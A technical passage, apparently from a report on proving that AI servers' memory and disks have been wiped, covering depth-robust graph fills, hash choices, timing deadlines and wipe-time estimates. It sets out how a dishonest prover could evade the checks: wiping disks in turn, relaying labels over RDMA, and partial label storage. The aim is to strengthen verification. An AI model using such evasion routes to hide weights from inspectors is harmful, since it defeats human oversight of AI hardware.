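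Bursuc and colleagues designed a graph that avoids both problems. Its central property is *depth-robustness*. Suppose the final fill has *m* labels, and a cheater keeps only *s* labels, fewer than *m*, from anywhere in the graph. In a depth-robust graph, at least *m* − *s* of the final labels then each lie at the end of a path of at least γ labels, none of which the cheater kept. To answer a challenge for one of these final labels, the cheater has to compute the whole path. The toy graph has this property with *m* = 4 and γ = 2.

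The construction starts from a single node and repeatedly joins two copies of the graph built so far. The copies are linked by a *connector*, a network with separate paths from any group of inputs to any equally large group of outputs. A cheater who keeps a few labels in the connector can block only a few of these paths. The machine stores labels only from the second copy, so each stored label depends on many labels in the first. If it stored the first copy's labels too, the fill would include some that are easy to recompute, such as the first label, which takes one hash.

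A graph that fills 2^*k* locations has a γ of 2^*k* and takes about 2(*k*² + *k* + 3) hashes for each label it stores. This is 46 hashes per label for 16 locations and 550 for 65,536. When samdorey covered 130 GiB with a single graph, the machine had to compute about 2,084 labels for each one it kept.

This overhead is much lower if the machine fills its memory with many separate smaller graphs. Bursuc and colleagues prove that a set of separate graphs has the same γ as its members, so splitting the memory is safe as long as each graph is deep enough. To build the labels in place, samdorey's program first writes a node's number and its list of parents into the slot where the label will go, then overwrites them with the label.

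The verifier does not need to store the fill, because it can recompute just the graphs it asks about, before or after the machine replies. Recomputing a graph with 65,536 locations takes about 36 million hashes, or just under a second at the rate samdorey measured.

### How many hashes fit into the deadline

The verifier needs the cheater to run out of time before it can rebuild a missing label. Bursuc and colleagues write *q* for the number of hashes that the machine can compute before the deadline. The condition is

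*q* < γ

If it holds, a cheater can do little better on one challenge than answer from the labels it kept. A cheater that kept 90 per cent of the labels would have roughly a 90 per cent chance of passing one challenge, and a lower chance of passing every challenge in a series.

samdorey measured 40.9 million hashes a second for the function that fills DRAM, and allowed 1 millisecond for each reply. This gives

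*q* = 40,900,000 × 0.001 = 40,900

The graph's γ must be a power of two, and the smallest one above 40,900 is 65,536, so the condition holds with γ about 60 per cent larger than *q*. The deadline leaves plenty of time, since samdorey expects reading a value from memory to take about 100 nanoseconds and a data-centre switch to add only microseconds.

samdorey doesn't say whether the 40.9 million hashes a second is the rate of one thread or of the whole processor, and the calculation depends on which it is. The estimated wipe time of 43 minutes suggests one thread. Filling a tray's DRAM with graphs of this size takes about 16.5 trillion hashes, so the tray would have to compute more than 6 billion a second to finish in that time, over 150 times the measured rate.

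If 40.9 million hashes per second is the rate of one thread, the 32 threads in samdorey's test could together compute about 1.3 million hashes in a millisecond, which is twenty times γ. The theorem's condition then fails as written, because Bursuc and colleagues count every hash the machine computes between challenge and reply.

A cheater would find it hard to use all those threads. The hash for each label on a missing path needs the label before it, so the machine has to compute the path in order. More cores can rebuild other labels at the same time, as in the toy graph, but they can't shorten the path. The time needed to rebuild it depends on how fast one core can compute hashes in sequence, and 40,900 is probably a fair estimate of that speed.

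Bursuc and colleagues prove this ordering as a step towards their theorem, and build on earlier work by Alwen and others that allows parallel hashing. A version of the theorem that counts successive steps instead of total hashes therefore looks achievable, but someone would have to write out the proof. Until then, a verifier could satisfy the existing theorem for 32 threads by raising γ to about 2.1 million, which would require roughly 70 per cent more hashing, or by shortening the deadline to 40 microseconds, if its timing is precise enough. Other processors in the tray would add to the total.

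The margin is rather thin even for a single core. A cheater who could compute a hash every 15 nanoseconds would break the condition, and samdorey measured 24 nanoseconds per hash. Faster cores, overclocking or better code might close some of that gap. Doubling γ to 131,072 would raise the margin to more than threefold and require about 12 per cent more hashing, which seems well worth doing.

### Choosing the hash functions

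Computing the labels requires a function that is fast on short inputs, but most hash functions suit long ones. samdorey tested several functions on inputs of 56 to 192 bytes, using an AMD server processor and an NVIDIA H200 GPU. BLAKE3, a cryptographic hash, was the only sensible choice for the GPU. On the processor, DUAL-AES-PRF was faster because the chip has special instructions for AES encryption. samdorey therefore fills HBM with BLAKE3 labels, and DRAM and disks with DUAL-AES-PRF labels.

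samdorey argues that using two functions also prevents the GPU from recomputing labels for the processor's memory, and the processor from doing so for the GPU's. This overstates the protection. Both functions are public, and either chip can run either one. A GPU without AES instructions can still compute AES in ordinary software. The choice makes such help slower, and the verifier needs to know by how much.

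The processor helping the GPU is probably the more serious case. GPUs are fast because they run thousands of threads at once, which helps little when a path has to be computed in order. A processor core is usually much faster at such work. samdorey uses a γ of 32,768 for the GPU's memory, so to meet a 1-millisecond deadline a core would have to compute one BLAKE3 hash about every 30 nanoseconds. BLAKE3 is comparatively slow for short inputs on the processor, which helps the verifier. But γ for each store should be based on the fastest sequential rate of any chip in the tray, including chips that did not generate the fill.

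For security, the theorem assumes that H behaves like a *random oracle*, an ideal function that gives an independent random output for every new input, so nobody can learn an output without computing it. samdorey acknowledges that DUAL-AES-PRF is not a cryptographic hash but maintains that it meets this requirement.

That claim needs more support. Designers normally judge a function of this type by how random it looks to someone without its key, but here the prover needs the key to compute the labels and can also use it to run AES backwards. DUAL-AES-PRF is built from CBC-MAC. In an ordinary CBC-MAC, someone who knows the key, the output and all but one 16-byte block of the input can work out the missing block. A cheater might therefore store only half of a 32-byte label and recover the rest from another label that depends on it.

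This might not work against the doubled version or against this particular graph, but a cryptographer should check before anyone relies on it. Using BLAKE3 everywhere would avoid the doubt, though filling DRAM and disks would take longer.

### What the theorem proves

The theorem assumes an ideal hash function and limits how often a machine can answer correctly if it uses less memory than the fill requires. The limit holds even if an accomplice with unlimited memory and computing power reloads the machine's memory between challenges, as long as the accomplice cannot help between a challenge and its reply.

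The strength of the limit depends on how the cheater behaves. Bursuc and colleagues get their best result for a *graph-restricted* cheater. It may compress, cut up or combine labels in any way before storing them, but it never guesses, meaning that it hashes only valid inputs and gives only correct answers. Such a cheater needs practically the whole memory to pass every challenge with certainty.

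For a cheater who may guess, the proof has to account for extra information about which hashes were useful. This reduces the number of bits that each label provably occupies from *w* to

*w* − log₂ *m* − log₂ *q*

With 256-bit labels covering the DRAM of a GB200 tray, and *q* at 40,900, about 206 bits remain, so the theorem cannot rule out a guessing cheater that passes while using a fifth of the DRAM for something else. Nobody appears to know how to do this, and the gap may reflect only the method of proof. Bursuc and colleagues leave closing it to future work. A verifier who wants a firm guarantee against every kind of cheater would do better with a streamed fill, where the corresponding loss is only 0.4 per cent.

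Whoever implements the protocol still has to measure *q* on the actual hardware, enforce the deadline, and make sure that the replies come from the right machine. Bursuc and colleagues suggest visual inspection for the last of these. The theorem covers only the memory in the graph at the time of the challenges.

### Seven protocols on small devices

Gil-Pons and colleagues ran the first side-by-side test of erasure protocols on real hardware. They programmed seven protocols on three Texas Instruments microcontrollers running at 16 to 48 MHz. A laptop about a metre away, connected over Bluetooth, acted as the verifier. They also compared six implementations of hash functions.

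Three of the protocols come from Bursuc and colleagues: the streamed fill, the full graph, and a lighter version that fills memory with many tiny graphs. Each used 71 timed challenges, enough to guarantee that 90 per cent of the memory was erased, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of error. The test also included a 2015 protocol by Karame and Li, which was meant to improve on Perito and Tsudik's. The table gives total times in seconds with the fastest hash function for each device.

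| Protocol | Fill | Memory erased | F5529, 2 KB | FR5994, 2 KB | CC2652, 8 KB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perito and Tsudik | streamed | all, without formal proof | 2.9 | 2.4 | 23.2 |
| Karame and Li | streamed | all, without formal proof | 2.9 | 2.4 | 23.3 |
| Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs | generated | all | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Karvelas and Kiayias | generated | 1/32 | 16.7 | 5.1 | 1.3 |
| Bursuc and colleagues, streamed | streamed | 90% | 6.8 | 6.8 | 29.7 |
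| Bursuc and colleagues, full graph | generated | 90% | 31.1 | 13.3 | 8.7 |
| Bursuc and colleagues, light graphs | generated | 90% | 18.3 | 9.3 | 7.2 |

No protocol was fastest on every device. Streaming the data was faster than generating it on the F5529 and FR5994, but much slower on the CC2652. The researchers attribute the difference to Bluetooth, since the CC2652 handled each message through a complete modern Bluetooth system while the other two used a simpler module. The CC2652 also has a faster processor and a built-in circuit for the SHA-256 hash function.

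The choice of hash function made an even larger difference. On the CC2652, filling 8 KB with the full graph took 2.1 seconds with the SHA-256 circuit and 60 seconds with Ascon, a function designed for small devices. An AES-based hash was by far the fastest on the FR5994, which has an AES circuit, but it was slower than BLAKE3 on the CC2652, which also has an AES circuit. These results support samdorey's decision to test hash functions on the hardware itself and to use different ones for different chips.

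The measured times are a poor guide to AI servers, because a tray's HBM and DRAM hold about 200 million times as much as the largest area tested. The quadratic protocol of Dziembowski, Kazana and Wichs is among the fastest at 8 KB but would be far too slow on a server. The researchers erased a fixed block of memory rather than a whole device, and they measured speed but did not try to cheat the protocols. They had also helped design three of the seven protocols.

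Their measurements show how demanding the condition *q* < γ can be. On the CC2652, each challenge for the light graphs took about 93 milliseconds, almost all of it communication, while each hash took about 0.05 milliseconds. If the light graphs had a γ of 16, as in Bursuc and colleagues' example, a cheater could rebuild a missing label in as little as 0.8 milliseconds. To notice this delay, the verifier would have to predict the length of an honest Bluetooth exchange to within 1 per cent. The full graph has a γ of 256 at this memory size, which raises the delay to about 14 milliseconds.

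## Stopping data from being moved elsewhere during the wipe

An erasure proof shows that enough memory to hold the fill existed somewhere when the challenges arrived. The verifier must also make sure that this memory was in the machine under test, and that the machine's old contents were not being held on a neighbouring machine during the test. This is fairly easy for a sensor with one memory and one radio. But AI servers have very fast links to each other, which a prover can use either to move hidden data out of whichever store the verifier is testing, or to keep the fill elsewhere while leaving the hidden data in place.

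### Two disks wiped in turn

Suppose a server has two 4 TB disks, A and B, and the prover wants to keep a 1 TB model. The verifier starts with disk A. The prover copies the model to B, fills A honestly and answers every challenge. When the verifier moves on to B, the prover copies the model back to A, overwriting fill data that the verifier won't check again, and then fills B honestly. Both disks pass, but the prover still has the model on disk A.

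samdorey therefore requires the prover to wipe all the storage in the system simultaneously. More disks make a wipe in turn even weaker, because the hidden data only have to fit on the disks that the verifier is not testing at that moment. The four data disks of a GB200 tray hold 15.36 TB. If the verifier tested them one at a time, the prover could keep up to 11.52 TB and every disk would still pass.

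Data can also be moved from one tray to another during the wipe. Copying 1 TB over a 400 Gb/s link takes 20 seconds, far less than the 43 minutes that samdorey estimates for wiping one tray, excluding its disks. The verifier may be unable to see the traffic between trays.

The stores can fill at different speeds, as long as they are all full when the challenges begin. It would make sense to fill the disks first, which takes about a day, and the HBM and DRAM last, since the processor needs some DRAM as a workspace for generating the disks' labels. However, the tray can do no other work until its slowest disk is full.

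The verifier also has to mix disk and DRAM challenges. If all the disk challenges came first, the prover could reload the disks as soon as the DRAM challenges began. samdorey draws locations at random from memory and disk together. The proof by Bursuc and colleagues also relies on the challenges being independent. When no challenge depends on an earlier one, a cheater who rearranges the memory between challenges does no better than one who picks the best arrangement and keeps it.

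Trujillo-Rasua's 2019 protocol lacked this property. It filled the device's memory with the states of an automaton, and each challenge moved the device from one state to another. Bursuc and colleagues noticed that a cheater could discard any state that later challenges could no longer reach. The original security analysis missed this because it treated messages as abstract symbols and did not model how much memory a cheater needs.

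A simultaneous wipe has to cover every store that could exchange data with the machine during the test. Cankaya proposes grouping servers inside a perimeter that only monitored links cross. For machines that run finished models, he thinks the perimeter could be as small as a pod of a few hundred accelerators. At four GPUs to a tray, 50 to 100 trays would have to stop work and fill their memory and disks at the same time. For training, the perimeter might have to enclose the whole cluster, unless the verifier can monitor the much faster links that carry training traffic.

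### Keeping the fill on another machine

In a *relay*, the prover leaves the hidden data in place and stores the displaced part of the fill on a second machine. When the verifier asks for a missing label, the first machine gets it from the second and returns the correct value over the expected cable.

Criminals and researchers have used the same idea against cards and locks. *An optimal distance-bounding protocol* (Trujillo-Rasua, Mauw and Toro-Pozo, 2016) lists relay attacks on chip-and-PIN bank cards, keyless cars and Google Wallet. In the car attack, a thief extends the radio link between a car and a key inside the owner's house. The key responds correctly, and the car cannot measure how far the response has travelled.

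Generating the fill from a seed makes relaying easier. Once the accomplice has the 32-byte seed, it can compute the labels, so the two machines only need to exchange a location and a 32-byte label for each challenge. A streamed fill is harder to relay because the first machine would have to forward every byte it did not store. Hiding a 1 TB model would mean forwarding 1 TB of random data, which is feasible on a data-centre network but difficult over a slow hidden channel.

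If the prover has a fast link, moving the hidden data out and back works as well as relaying. A relay is more useful when the hidden data must stay on the machine or when the only outgoing link is too slow to move a large model. Hostile code, for example, must stay on the machine to control the replies.

The deadline needed to stop a relay depends on how long a remote fetch takes. The first three figures below come from Cankaya's 2026 working paper. The remote fetch uses remote direct memory access (RDMA), which lets one machine read another's memory over the network without waiting for the other's processor.

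| Event | Time in microseconds |
|---|---|
| Reading a value from local DRAM | about 0.1 |
| RDMA round trip to another machine | 1 to 2 |
| Small random read from a very fast SSD | about 3 |
| samdorey's deadline for a reply | 1,000 |

A deadline of 1 millisecond leaves the prover time for 500 to 1,000 remote fetches in sequence, and it needs only one. samdorey writes that the timeout is too short for the prover to retrieve the data from another device, but this can't be right for a machine in the same data centre. samdorey's own estimates of memory and switch delays suggest that the prover would have enough time.

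samdorey chose 1 millisecond as a safe overestimate of the round trip. It is safe against recomputation, because a graph too deep to recompute within a millisecond is also too deep to recompute in less time. But overestimating is a mistake when the threat is relaying, because every extra microsecond gives a cheating prover more time to fetch the answer from elsewhere. The deadline therefore limits how much a prover can recompute but does not stop it from relaying. The theorem of Bursuc and colleagues then does not apply, because it assumes that no accomplice can help between a challenge and its reply.

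For disks, a relay can meet any deadline that an honest disk can meet, because even the fast SSD in the table takes longer to answer than an RDMA fetch from a neighbour's DRAM. Disks make up about nine tenths of a tray's capacity, so for most of the tray the verifier has to cut the links or make sure that no machine within reach has room for the displaced fill. Wiping everything within reach simultaneously leaves no such room, which stops both relaying and moving.

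### Cutting the cables

The simplest remedy is to disconnect the machine from its networks. Cankaya writes that proof of full memory depends on ruling out RDMA, either by timing or by physical disconnection. For a GB200 tray, disconnection means removing the links to the other GPUs in the rack, to shared storage, to the ordinary network and to the management network. The one remaining data cable should run directly to the verifier's own device, without passing through the prover's switches, so that the verifier can identify the machine by following the cable. The power has to stay on because HBM and DRAM would lose the fill without it.

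Small wireless devices are harder to isolate. Perito and Tsudik's protocol relied on jamming the radio signals of every nearby device except the one under test. Trujillo-Rasua objects that attackers can get around jamming and that jamming may be illegal in some radio bands. Bursuc and colleagues mention a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves, as an alternative, but describe isolation in general as cumbersome.

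A server without its network cables could still communicate through a hidden radio or variations in the power it draws. Cankaya expects radio and power lines to be the fastest hidden channels. He recommends jamming and power-line filters, and thinks keeping such a channel below kilobits per second is much more realistic than eliminating it.

The 1-millisecond deadline is useful against an accomplice on a channel this slow. At 1 kilobit per second, moving a 1 TB model would take about 250 years. A relay needs to carry only one 256-bit label at a time, but even that would take a quarter of a second, about 250 times the deadline. Delivering a label in time would require at least 256 kilobits per second, not counting the time to send the question. So a verifier who unplugs the machine can keep the loose deadline and does not need to suppress hidden channels completely.

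This argument assumes that the verifier finds every cable and that nobody has fitted the tray with a fast radio. Cankaya's plan for monitored data centres includes sensors that raise an alarm if servers emit suspicious amounts of radio or sound. A verifier could put similar sensors around a single tray on a bench.

### Limiting how far away the answer can come from

*Distance-bounding protocols* try to exclude accomplices without unplugging anything. The verifier sends an unpredictable challenge, starts a clock and stops it when the reply arrives. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within a time Δ must have come from a distance *d* of at most

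*d* = *c*Δ / 2

where *c* is the speed of light, and the factor of two allows for the journey out and back.

Trujillo-Rasua proves that no erasure protocol can work if an accomplice may stand in the same place as the prover. The prover can give the accomplice its keys and let it send every message, and the exchange looks the same to the verifier. He also proves, within his symbolic model, that a protocol can succeed if every accomplice is at least *c*Δ/2 away from the verifier.

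The formula gives discouraging results for a data centre. A deadline of 1 millisecond excludes only accomplices more than 150 km away. A deadline of 1 microsecond excludes those more than 150 metres away, which may not exclude any machine in the same building. To exclude a machine one metre away, the verifier would need a deadline of about 7 nanoseconds, but an honest machine needs more than ten times that long just to read its DRAM.

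Within a data centre, the speed of light gives almost no protection against a relay. Any protection comes from the delay in network cards and switches, which make an RDMA round trip take 1 to 2 microseconds, while light needs only a few nanoseconds. A rival state might be able to build faster equipment. Bursuc and colleagues argue that distance bounding can work with messages longer than the single bits of the classic protocols. They cite a payment-card standard that times 32-bit packets and an earlier demonstration with longer messages. The demonstration assumed that attackers use only off-the-shelf hardware, which is reasonable for thieves but less so for Cankaya's worst case.

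The verifier also has to do the timing. Trujillo-Rasua examined a variant of an earlier erasure protocol in which the device under test measured its own distance from the verifier. A dishonest device could give its secret key to a distant accomplice, who completed the timed rounds in its place and sent the expected confirmation, although neither had erased anything. Because the verifier did no timing, it could not detect how far away the accomplice was, and one accomplice could do this for many infected devices.

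### A clock beside the memory

The verifier can also put its own timing device, or probe, as close to the memory as possible. Cankaya uses the term *response-time domain* for a set of memory locations whose response times differ by less than the probe can measure. A probe several switches away may not be able to tell the machines in a rack apart, but one plugged into the server may be able to tell its DRAM from everything else.

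Cankaya's figures suggest that a probe at the server's own network port could work. A relayed reply would arrive 1 to 2 microseconds late. If the server's software reads the network card directly, bypassing the usual operating-system routines, the card's timing varies by tens to low hundreds of nanoseconds. He estimates that the relay delay would be about ten times this variation.

But he adds that, to his knowledge, nobody has yet used network timing to tell one server's DRAM or HBM from another's. He calls for measurements of how quickly different memories respond to probes in different places, and for a protocol whose challenges the prover can't predict. He also lists a then unpublished project that would fill a machine's DRAM, HBM and caches with the verifier's data and query it over the network.

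If such a probe works, it would also make the wipe faster. At the rate samdorey measured, one core could compute only about 120 hashes within a 3-microsecond deadline. Graphs with a γ of 256 would then leave a twofold margin, and they need about 150 hashes per stored label, compared with 550 for the graphs samdorey used.

Existing systems solve the easier problem of distinguishing fast memory from slower storage in or near the same device. Two designs for mobile phones, *memory-printing* (2010) and LightSec (2011), force malware to move from working memory into slower flash and then detect the delay. Both can use the phone's SIM card as the clock. Cankaya notes that the SIM's connection is slow but its delay is steady, which matters more for timing.

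SAGE, a 2023 system for checking what a GPU is running, applies a similar idea to accelerators. As Cankaya summarises it, SAGE runs a checksum program that occupies every processing block and register on the GPU, so the data have to sit in HBM. The clock runs in an SGX enclave, an Intel trusted execution environment in the same server. The enclave is one PCIe connection (the standard link between a processor and its add-in cards) away from the GPU, which is close enough for the timing to distinguish HBM from memory outside the GPU. However, the verifier has to trust Intel's enclave inside the prover's own machine, and researchers have broken SGX several times.

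MULTIPASS, part of a 2025 system called TrustCheckpoints, needs no trusted component inside the machine under test. The machine must evaluate a randomly chosen polynomial, and a mathematical limit links the time this takes to the memory available. According to Cankaya, any extra data pushes part of the work out of the chip's fast internal memory, and the resulting delay reveals the cheating. A trusted microcontroller next to the device times the computation over a dedicated link, whose delay may vary by less than a microsecond. A rival state's verifier could supply this microcontroller itself, which it could not do with SAGE's enclave. But the method tests only on-chip memory, which accounts for just 1 to 2 GB of the memory in a GB200 tray.

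### What a test on an H100 measured

The largest of these tests with timings in the available accounts used an NVIDIA H100. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) tested whether a block of random data was still in the GPU's HBM or had moved to the host's DRAM. They loaded 60 GB of random data and sent challenges at unpredictable times, up to two minutes apart. For each challenge, the GPU combined the data with a fresh random number and then ran Argon2id, a hash function that makes many scattered reads from memory.

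Across 550 measurements, the GPU took at least 350 milliseconds longer to reply when the data were in host memory and had to cross the PCIe link. The two cases were still easy to tell apart when the researchers ran the test remotely. When they ran a language model with 72 billion parameters on the same GPU, the model and the random data did not both fit, so part of the random data spilled into host memory and the replies became visibly slower.

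This gap is more than 100,000 times as large as the 1 to 2 microseconds that Cankaya's probe would have to detect. The difference comes from the challenge design. A request for one label adds the delay of one remote fetch, but Monfared and colleagues make the GPU work through the whole block, so the delays from many fetches add up.

But a long calculation also gives the prover time to send the entire job elsewhere. A second H100 holding the same 60 GB would return the answer just as quickly, apart from a few microseconds of network delay that no one would notice. Monfared and colleagues accept this. They propose a fingerprint based on small rounding differences, which can tell one GPU model from another but not two GPUs of the same model. An identical substitute doesn't matter for their purpose, which is estimating how heavily someone is using a GPU, but it would defeat a wipe check, and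 each GPU in a GB200 rack has 71 identical substitutes.

The 60 GB block also left part of the HBM free, about 20 GB on the usual 80 GB version of the card. The difference in access speed between HBM and the processors' DRAM would probably be smaller on a GB200 tray, where the GPUs reach that DRAM over a faster link than PCIe. Monfared and colleagues did not set a pass threshold or measure the test's error rate, and they describe their measurements as indicators rather than cryptographic proof.

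### A tray on a bench and a tray in a cluster

A machine awaiting shipment avoids most of these difficulties. The verifier can take the tray out of its rack, remove the data disks or leave them to fill overnight, and connect a single data cable. Only one tray has to be full at a time. Because the tray has no fast link to an accomplice, the 1-millisecond deadline is enough and microsecond timing is unnecessary. The seller may still have a copy of the model elsewhere, but the buyer or inspector cares only about what leaves with the machine.

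In a running cluster, neighbouring machines could store data for the machine being wiped or help it cheat the test. Unplugging one tray for each wipe would stop data from moving during the test, but the prover could copy a model out beforehand and load it again once the cables were reconnected. Wiping the whole pod at once would prevent the neighbours from being used this way, but it requires stopping every tray in the pod. To detect copies that left the pod earlier, the verifier would need records of the traffic across the perimeter, which Cankaya's network taps are meant to provide.

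## How long a full wipe takes

Overwriting a memory or disk takes at least its capacity divided by its write speed. The table gives this minimum for one GB200 compute tray with all its memory and disks being written at once, using nominal speeds for HBM and DRAM. The disk speed comes from the Destroyinator, a machine that 45Drives builds for erasing disks in bulk. According to Tyson's *The NVMe Destroyinator can wipe 16 NVMe drives simultaneously*, it reaches up to 64 GB/s, or 4 GB/s per drive.

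| Store | Capacity | Write speed | Shortest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM on four GPUs | 744 GB | 8 TB/s per GPU | 0.02 seconds |
| DRAM on two processors | 960 GB | 0.5 TB/s per processor | 1 second |
| Four data disks | 15.36 TB | 4 GB/s per disk | 16 minutes |
| Boot disk | 1.92 TB | 4 GB/s | 8 minutes |

A tray could overwrite its memory in about a second and its disks in about 15 minutes. The disk figure is optimistic because it assumes the maximum rate of 64 GB/s. A proof of erasure takes longer because it needs incompressible data, which the tray has to compute or the verifier has to send.

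### Tests on a Raspberry Pi and an H200 server

The published wipe times for AI servers come mainly from tests at the engineering company Amodo Design, described by samdorey. Cankaya, who cites the tests, calls the work early-stage.

The tests began with a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, with 2 GB of memory and an attached SSD. The first difficulty was accessing the physical memory directly. An operating system gives each program virtual addresses and decides which physical memory they correspond to. When memory runs short, it moves some of the contents to disk. A program that seems to have filled the memory may therefore have filled part of the disk instead. Linux can expose the physical memory directly, but most versions disable this for security reasons. samdorey found that even with direct access enabled, Linux might pause the wiping program or shut it down to reclaim memory.

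samdorey's solution was to build the wiping program into the core of a stripped-down Linux system, which had no display drivers and which the Pi loaded over the network at each start. The prover's program and the verifier's used the same code for the graph and the hashes, so both would compute the same labels. Mistakes about which memory to leave alone crashed the machine. A simple version running on one core eventually cleared more than 1,900 MB of the memory and the whole SSD, though slowly. The team then sped it up by using several cores, and by using instructions that apply one operation to several values at once.

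The hash tests used a larger machine, with a 32-core AMD EPYC 9335 processor and NVIDIA H200 NVL GPUs. SipHash, another short-input function, was also faster than BLAKE3 on the processor, but the DRAM estimates are based on DUAL-AES-PRF's rate of 40.9 million hashes a second.

Bursuc and colleagues ran a prototype of their protocol on a desktop computer and simulated erasing 32 KB in a quarter of a second. If its labels were 32 bytes long, the prototype computed just under a million hashes a second, so samdorey's code was more than forty times as fast. They wrote the prototype to show that the machine could build the graph in place, and left a thorough study of speed to later work.

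### Why 130 GiB would take 61 hours

samdorey works through an example with 130 GiB of memory. At 32 bytes each, about 4.4 billion labels fill it. If the machine could store every label it computed, this would take less than two minutes:

4.4 × 10⁹ ÷ (40.9 × 10⁶ per second) ≈ 107 seconds

But most labels in the graph are scaffolding, which the machine discards. To get 4.4 billion usable labels from a single graph, it has to compute about 9.1 trillion in total:

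9.1 × 10¹² ÷ (40.9 × 10⁶ per second) ≈ 61 hours

Bursuc and colleagues' exact formula for the number of hashes confirms the larger number. It gives 9.1 trillion hashes for a graph with 2³² usable labels. Such a graph covers 128 GiB, which is 2 GiB more than the example, but the difference doesn't matter in practice.

Samdorey's correction to the first published results also concerns the distinction between usable labels and scaffolding. The original calculation left out part of the requirement to store only labels that are hard to recompute, which made a wipe look much faster than a secure one can be. The 61-hour and 43-minute figures both come from the corrected analysis.

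### How chunking brings the estimate down to 43 minutes

Splitting the memory into chunks, each with its own smaller graph, reduces the scaffolding and also lets every core work on a different graph.

The 65,536-label graphs that suit a 1-millisecond deadline cut the overhead from about 2,084 hashes per stored label to 550, so the same 130 GiB needs 2.4 trillion hashes instead of 9.1 trillion. If 40.9 million hashes a second is the speed of one core, this would take one core about 16 hours and 32 cores about half an hour. Most of the speedup comes from running the cores in parallel.

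Smaller graphs also need less working space per core, so the wipe can cover more of the memory. A graph of this size occupies only 2 MB, which should let much of the calculation stay in the processor's cache instead of waiting for DRAM. On the GPU, samdorey also saves working space by having several threads work on the same graph and compute all the labels at one level together.

By scaling the H200 machine's results to the memory sizes in a GB200 tray, samdorey estimated that wiping the tray's HBM and DRAM would take 2,565 seconds, or 43 minutes. Nobody measured this on a GB200, but a rough check supports it. If each of the 144 cores across the tray's two Grace processors matched the speed of an AMD core, they would fill the 960 GB of DRAM in about 47 minutes. Grace uses Arm cores, which might run DUAL-AES-PRF faster or slower than the AMD chip did, and a short test on one Grace processor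 would show which.

The GPUs use graphs half as large, which need 486 hashes per label. To fill 186 GB of HBM within 43 minutes, each GPU must compute at least 1.1 billion BLAKE3 hashes a second.

The time to wipe a tray's memory also depends on the size of the graphs, which the verifier chooses to suit the deadline. samdorey lists further tests of this effect as future work, but the hash counts give a good idea of it. If the time is proportional to the number of hashes, doubling the graphs to 131,072 labels for a better safety margin would raise it from 43 minutes to about 48, and using graphs with 2.1 million labels to satisfy the existing theorem for 32 threads would raise it to about 73. A probe beside the server that could enforce a 3-microsecond deadline would allow graphs of 256 labels and reduce the time to about 12 minutes.

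### The disk that slowed down

The disks add much more time. samdorey filled a 1 TB SSD with an advertised write speed of 4,000 MB/s, at which the job should take just over four minutes. The drive kept to that speed for about 12 GiB, then fluctuated between 70 and 180 MiB/s. Filling it took about 1 hour and 35 minutes, at an average of 160 MiB/s.

Many SSDs behave like this because they use part of their flash as a fast cache. A flash cell can hold several bits, but writing only one is faster. The drive therefore writes new data at one bit per cell and packs it more densely later, when idle. This suits a home computer, which writes in short bursts. A wipe writes continuously, so the cache fills up and the drive has to do the slower, denser writing during the wipe. samdorey says the cache is around 30 GB on most 1 TB drives.

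Writing 15 TB at 160 MiB/s takes about 25 hours, which is the source of samdorey's estimate of over 24 hours for a GB200 system. The estimate assumes that a server's disks are as slow as the test drive and that the server fills them one after another. The next table relaxes both assumptions for a tray's four data disks.

| Sustained speed of each disk | One disk after another | All four at once |
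|---|---|---|
| 160 MiB/s (the test drive) | 25 hours | 6.4 hours |
| 1 GB/s | 4.3 hours | 64 minutes |
| 4 GB/s (the Destroyinator's maximum) | 64 minutes | 16 minutes |

Data-centre disks generally sustain their write speed much better than this, because their buyers expect continuous writing. A sustained rate of 1 GB/s is a cautious assumption for a 3.84 TB model, and several GB/s is common. samdorey also expects newer drives to do better and plans to test writing to several in parallel, but still thinks the amount of disk space will be the largest constraint. For a tray with ordinary data-centre disks, the 24-hour figure is probably at least twenty times the actual writing time.

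### Hashing as the next bottleneck

Faster disks shorten the wipe only if the tray can generate the fill quickly enough, which the 24-hour estimate does not account for. The four data disks hold 16 times as much as the DRAM. If the processors need 43 minutes to generate the fill for the DRAM, they need about 11.5 hours for the disks, however fast the disks are.

The test on the 1 TB drive could not have revealed this problem. Generating labels properly at 4,000 MB/s would have required about 69 billion hashes a second, but 32 cores at 40.9 million each can compute only 1.3 billion. The test therefore probably measured how fast the drive could accept data and left out most of the work of generating the labels.

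samdorey suggests using the GPUs to generate the disks' labels if hashing becomes the bottleneck. To keep four disks busy at 4 GB/s each, every GPU in the tray would have to compute about 60 billion hashes a second. That is more than fifty times the minimum rate implied by the 43-minute estimate. The GPUs' real speed may well exceed that minimum, but it would have to do so by a very wide margin.

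Cutting the deadline from 1 millisecond to 100 microseconds would not help much either. It would allow graphs of 8,192 labels, which need 370 hashes per label instead of 550, but the processors would still take nearly eight hours. With generated data, a tray with good disks would therefore need most of a working day for a full wipe, nearly all of it spent hashing.

### Sending the data instead

Streaming avoids the hashing altogether. samdorey's estimate of two to three hours for a 500 TB rack comes from dividing that capacity by the speed of one 400 Gb/s link:

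500 × 10¹² bytes ÷ (50 × 10⁹ bytes per second) = 10,000 seconds ≈ 2.8 hours

This is much less than the 11.5 hours needed to generate the fill for a tray's disks, so streaming is faster for a full wipe if the disks can keep up. Split across 18 trays, the stream delivers about 2.8 GB/s to each tray, four times the rate at which four drives like samdorey's could write.

A single 400 Gb/s link is enough for all the volatile memory in a rack. GIGABYTE (2026) lists up to 13.5 TB of HBM and 17 TB of DRAM for a GB200 rack, and sending that much data over the link takes about 10 minutes. It would take longer than 43 minutes only if the link served more than about 75 trays.

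A verifier could also use a link to every compute tray instead of one per rack. Lenovo describes network connections of up to 800 Gb/s for its GB300 compute tray, and four disks writing at 4 GB/s each would need only 128 Gb/s. Disk write speed would then be the limit, and the wipe would take about 16 minutes.

The verifier has the harder job, because it has to produce all this noise. The disks in a rack would absorb 288 GB/s. If one core can produce 3 GB/s with a cipher, a conservative assumption for a processor with AES instructions, the verifier needs about 100 cores for each rack. It could reduce this work by sending the same noise to every tray, but only if the trays can't communicate with each other. Otherwise one tray could keep a single copy and use it to answer the verifier's checks for several trays.

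Generating the data on the trays still makes sense where the only connection to the verifier is slow, or where thousands of trays have to wipe their memory at once. Each tray uses its own processors, so the time doesn't increase with the number of trays. The two methods could also be combined, with the tray generating the data for its HBM and DRAM while the verifier streams noise to the disks.

### The verifier's own work

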